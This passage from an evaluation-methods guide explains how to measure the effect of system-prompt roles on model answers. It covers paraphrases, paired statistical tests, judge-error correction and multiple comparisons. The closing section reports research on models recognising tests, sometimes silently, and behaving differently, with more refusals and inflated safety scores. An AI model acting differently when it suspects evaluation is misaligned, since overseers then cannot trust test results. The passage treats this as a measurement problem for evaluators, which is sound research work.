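Each frame needs several paraphrases, because a result that depends on one particular wording is weak evidence about the role. "You handle bookings for a travel agency", for example, is one way to describe a booking agent's job. The paraphrases should not introduce another frame by accident, as "You only handle bookings" does by adding a limit.

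Changes in wording can have large effects. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance varied by up to 45% between prompts with the same meaning, and *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which extra spaces or polite phrases changed models' predictions. These are mostly worst cases. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), researchers reworded the role, personal details and instructions given to models standing in for human participants, and scores moved by up to 13.3 percentage points. In all four combinations tested, rewording made less difference than the choice among the study's four ways of designing the simulated participants. A 10-point effect found with a single wording of a role could therefore easily come from the wording rather than the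 role.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared the effect of changing a persona with the effect of rewording one. They tested seven models with 162 personas, with "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it as a control, and with no persona. Results varied more across the 162 personas than across the paraphrases in every test, so the personas had effects beyond those of rewording. Refusal rates were less consistent and sometimes differed greatly between personas with the same meaning, such as "gay person" and "homosexual person", so a study of refusals needs paraphrases even more than a study of accuracy does.

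The researcher also needs a control frame, because any added sentence might distract the model. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) treats unrelated background text, such as historical trivia, as a separate kind of prompt change for this reason. "The town library has a clock above its door" has nine words, like the sentence about the booking assistant, but doesn't mention a job. If the library sentence removes as many warnings as the booking role does, the job probably isn't the cause. An unrelated role of the same length, such as "You are the ticket clerk of a puppet theatre", would show whether any job outside medicine has the effect. Ji and colleagues' paired study of roles had no such version.

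### Working out the difference

The simplest comparison uses two answers to each question, one without the role and one with it. In an example with invented numbers, the warning appears in 240 of the 400 answers without the role and 200 of the 400 with it.

| Number of questions (invented) | Warning with role | No warning with role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning without role | 170 | 70 | 240 |
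| No warning without role | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The role removes the warning from 70 answers and adds it to 30. Let b be the number lost, c the number gained and n the number of questions. The difference is

(b − c) / n = (70 − 30) / 400 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce such an imbalance. It uses only the 100 questions on which the two answers disagree, since the other 300 favour neither frame. If the role had no effect, about half of the 100 would change in each direction. The statistic is

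χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 100 = 16.

Chance alone would produce a value of 16 or more about six times in 100,000. Some papers, such as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it. Here that gives 39² / 100 = 15.2, which leads to the same conclusion.

An exact calculation is better when there are few disagreements. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method corrects eight of 20 answers and makes one right answer wrong. The improvement is 35 points, but it depends on only nine disagreements, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

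A small probability doesn't show how large the effect is, so the researcher also needs an interval. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(100 − 4) / 400 = 0.0245.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 5 to 15 points.

If the researcher ignored the pairing and treated the answers as coming from two unrelated sets of questions, the standard error would be

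√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.035

and the interval would widen to about 3 to 17 points. Pairing helps because some questions attract a warning under almost any frame and others rarely do. That variation cancels when each question is compared with itself. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision "free", since it requires no extra answers.

### When the judge makes mistakes

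In practice, the 240 and the 200 are counts of what a judge model labelled as warnings. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real warnings that it recognises, and its *specificity* is the share of answers without a warning that it labels correctly. Suppose people check a sample and find a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. If the true rate of warnings is θ, the judge reports a rate of

p = 0.90 × θ + 0.15 × (1 − θ)

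because it catches 90% of real warnings and mistakenly reports one in 15% of the other answers. Solving for θ gives the correction recommended in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Without the role, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.60, the same as the observed rate, because the judge misses 24 of the 240 real warnings and reports 24 that aren't there. With the role, the corrected rate is (0.50 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.467, compared with an observed 0.50. The correction increases the difference from 10 points to 13.3.

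The correction also widens the interval to about 7 to 20 points, even if we treat the sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction but allowed for uncertainty in both. Its judge had a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94, and in each of 10,000 repetitions the researchers randomly varied both values and the sample of papers.

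If the judge makes the same errors under both frames, those errors can't create a difference between the frames. They only shrink a real difference, here to three-quarters of its true size. Kaplan (2026) relies on this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to argue that a judge doesn't have to be perfect to detect changes in a model.

But a role changes how answers are written, which may affect how accurately the judge classifies them. Suppose the booking assistant puts its warnings in the middle of packing tips, and the judge recognises only 73% of them. With a true warning rate of 60%, the measured rate would be 0.73 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40, or about 50%. The whole 10-point difference would then come from the judge's errors. Correcting both frames with a sensitivity of 0.90 would widen this false difference to 13 points.

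*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind from a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. A correction that assumed the judge's error rates were the same for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero.

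The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from each frame, without seeing the system prompt, and to estimate the judge's errors separately. Cheng and colleagues checked their judge of oracular responses against two annotators, and a test of frames needs such a check for every frame. When the judge is poor, separate estimates can make the formula above very imprecise. Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

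θ = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

The number λ is smaller when the judge is less informative, so a bad judge has little influence. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 15 points, was too high. If the judge is that unreliable, the researcher should make a weaker claim or have people label more of the answers.

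The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the labels. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts and found no feature of their wording that consistently improved agreement between models. No wording is known to be safe, so the researcher should settle on the judge's prompt in advance and repeat the labelling with another version.

### A paired design with personalities instead of prompts

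In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a strict paired design. They gave each model the same questions with and without an induced personality, and had it always choose the most probable next token so that its wording didn't vary by chance. The personalities were high and low versions of five traits, such as openness and extraversion. The researchers induced them by changing the activity of selected neurons (small computing units inside the model), without changing the prompt.

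Their measure of effect is the change in accuracy for model m, persona p and test d:

ΔAcc = Acc(m, p, d) − Acc(m, no persona, d)

They also measured *direction consistency*, the share of models in which this change has the same sign as the average change. If accuracy falls on average and falls in three of four models, the consistency is 0.75.

Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every personality improved scores on an instruction-following test, by 10.9 to 15.1 points on average, with a consistency of about 0.98. Every personality lowered scores on a set of reasoning tasks, with a consistency of 1.00. The consistency was about 0.75 on tests of expert knowledge and multi-step reasoning.

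A consistency of 0.75 is only slightly above chance. Each model contributes to the average it is compared with, so four models with purely random effects would score about 0.67. The values near 1 are much stronger evidence.

Chen and colleagues attribute every difference from the baseline to the personality, but opposite personalities moved the scores in the same direction. Changing the neurons may have had an effect regardless of the trait. Altering unrelated neurons equally strongly would test this, as the sentence about the library clock does for a prompt. The researchers also compared high and low versions of each trait, which partly avoids the problem. High openness scored 11.2 points above low openness on average, a gap that is harder to explain as a side effect of the method. Neither comparison shows what a sentence in a system prompt would do. Ji and colleagues found that role prompts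 made models follow instructions less well, the opposite of Chen and colleagues' result.

### Repeated answers and small effects

A model can give the warning in one run and omit it in the next, even when the prompt is identical. If the researcher runs each of the 400 questions several times under each frame, the questions still provide only 400 independent pieces of evidence. The researcher should average the runs for each question under each frame, subtract one frame's average from the other's, and calculate the uncertainty from the 400 differences. The same applies to paraphrases. Kaplan had another model write six paraphrases of each question and kept them together when he resampled his data to calculate intervals. Resampling questions doesn't show how much the result depends on the wording of the role, so the researcher should also report the difference for each wording.

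Kaplan also ran a *null test*, comparing two sets of answers from the same model under identical conditions. In one group of questions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which matches the expected rate of about 5%. The researcher in the medicine test could do the same by running the no-role version twice. If a 95% interval often excludes zero when nothing has changed, the calculation is missing a source of variation.

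His formula for the smallest detectable effect also helps with planning. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors, which is about 7 points with the invented standard error of 2.45 points. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many questions, or 1,600.

When a test finds no significant effect, the researcher should report how large an effect it could have missed. If another role lowered the warning rate by 1 point, with the same standard error, the 90% interval would extend from a 3-point rise to a 5-point fall. The role could therefore be removing one warning in every 20 answers, which the travel agency might consider serious.

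#### A difference that appears only in one setting

Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, show how much a null result can depend on the setting. They gave four OpenAI models 18 customer-service tasks, with three attempts at each, under three arrangements:

- The agent had all the tools and used them itself.
- One assistant, whose abilities the agent knew, held all the tools.
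- Six specialists held different tools and information, and the agent had to discover who could do what. Each specialist answered only within its own job and never referred the agent to another.

The tasks and the definition of success stayed the same. Average success was 83% when the agent had the tools, 74% with one assistant and 45% with six specialists. In the planned comparison, all four models did worse with six specialists than with one assistant, but the drop was statistically clear only in the two older models, at 63 and 30 percentage points. The two newer models each dropped 11 points, with margins of error of more than 20 points.

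The arrangement also affected whether the benchmark detected differences between the models. With all the tools in one place, none of the six possible pairs of models differed significantly. With the specialists, five pairs did. These counts stayed the same after the researchers removed the tasks that every model solved or every model failed, so tasks that were too easy don't explain the result. But 18 tasks could reliably reveal only differences of about 20 points or more, so the models may still have differed in the simpler arrangements. Hsu and Lu estimate that distinguishing the best model from the worst would have taken about 104 tasks when the agent had the tools, 249 with one assistant, and about six with specialists.

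A role that seems harmless in a single chat answer could matter when the model has to collect information from others. In 72 of the 118 failures with specialists, the agent had contacted the right specialist but never got something it needed. The specialists were language models too, so the data don't show whether the agent asked badly or the specialist answered badly. The third arrangement also changed several things at once, including the number of participants, their narrow jobs and the lack of referrals. Giving the agent a list of who could do what would start to separate the effects of these changes.

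### Other sources of error

#### Many comparisons

If a researcher runs twenty independent tests of frames that have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The medicine test could involve that many comparisons, since it has four outcomes and may use several frames and more than one model. The researcher should name the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing.

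Holm's method, a simple correction for testing several outcomes, sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. For example, if four outcomes have probabilities of 0.00006, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.4, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The two smallest pass, but 0.03 fails, although it would be significant on its own. Hsu and Lu used this method to test whether gaps between models grew when they introduced the specialists, and three of the six comparisons passed. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, so the result needs confirmation on new tasks.

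#### Answer length

Roles often make answers longer, so the researcher can report the lengths and repeat the analysis on pairs of similar length, as Ji and colleagues did. The difference across all pairs shows what users get, and the comparison at similar length helps explain it. The similar-length comparison doesn't give the "true" effect, because the extra length is itself a result of the role, and a traveller benefits from a warning in an answer of any length. Setting a word limit would add another instruction, which models with a role may follow less well.

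#### Updates and settings

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If a researcher runs a task without the role in June and with it in August, an update could look like an effect of the role. Hsu and Lu used fixed, dated versions of three models, ran all the arrangements of a task close together in time, and rotated their order. They had no dated version of the fourth model. Running the frames close together still protects the comparison for such a model, but it may be impossible to repeat later.

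Two tests of a model with the same name and date can still give different results if reasoning is on in one and off in the other. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then asked it new medical questions. It gave harmful answers to 2% of them when it reasoned first and 42% when reasoning was off. A frame could also have different effects in the two settings, so the researcher should test the setting the travel agency uses, and preferably both.

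#### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. It measured success with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among models from the same company, the newest scored highest. The models were asked directly, so these scores don't show how often a model would suspect a test unprompted.

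The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), earlier studies link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. Kaplan cites another study in which such remarks made little difference.

If a model is equally likely to suspect a test under both frames, comparing them removes part of the problem. But a medical question sent to a booking assistant is odd, as is a system prompt about a library clock, and either might look more like a test than the bare question does. The researcher can have a judge model rate how test-like each version looks and search any visible reasoning for signs of suspicion. Under the scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026), even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" count.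 The researcher can then drop every question that raised suspicion under either frame and check whether the effect remains. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), models showed signs of suspicion about three times as often in one condition as in the other (2.7% versus 0.9%), but removing the flagged answers did not eliminate the difference under study.

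This check misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it examined distinguished tests from real use to some degree. Using real travellers' questions should make the test less obvious, but with a closed model the researcher can't rule out that the model recognised the test and didn't mention it.
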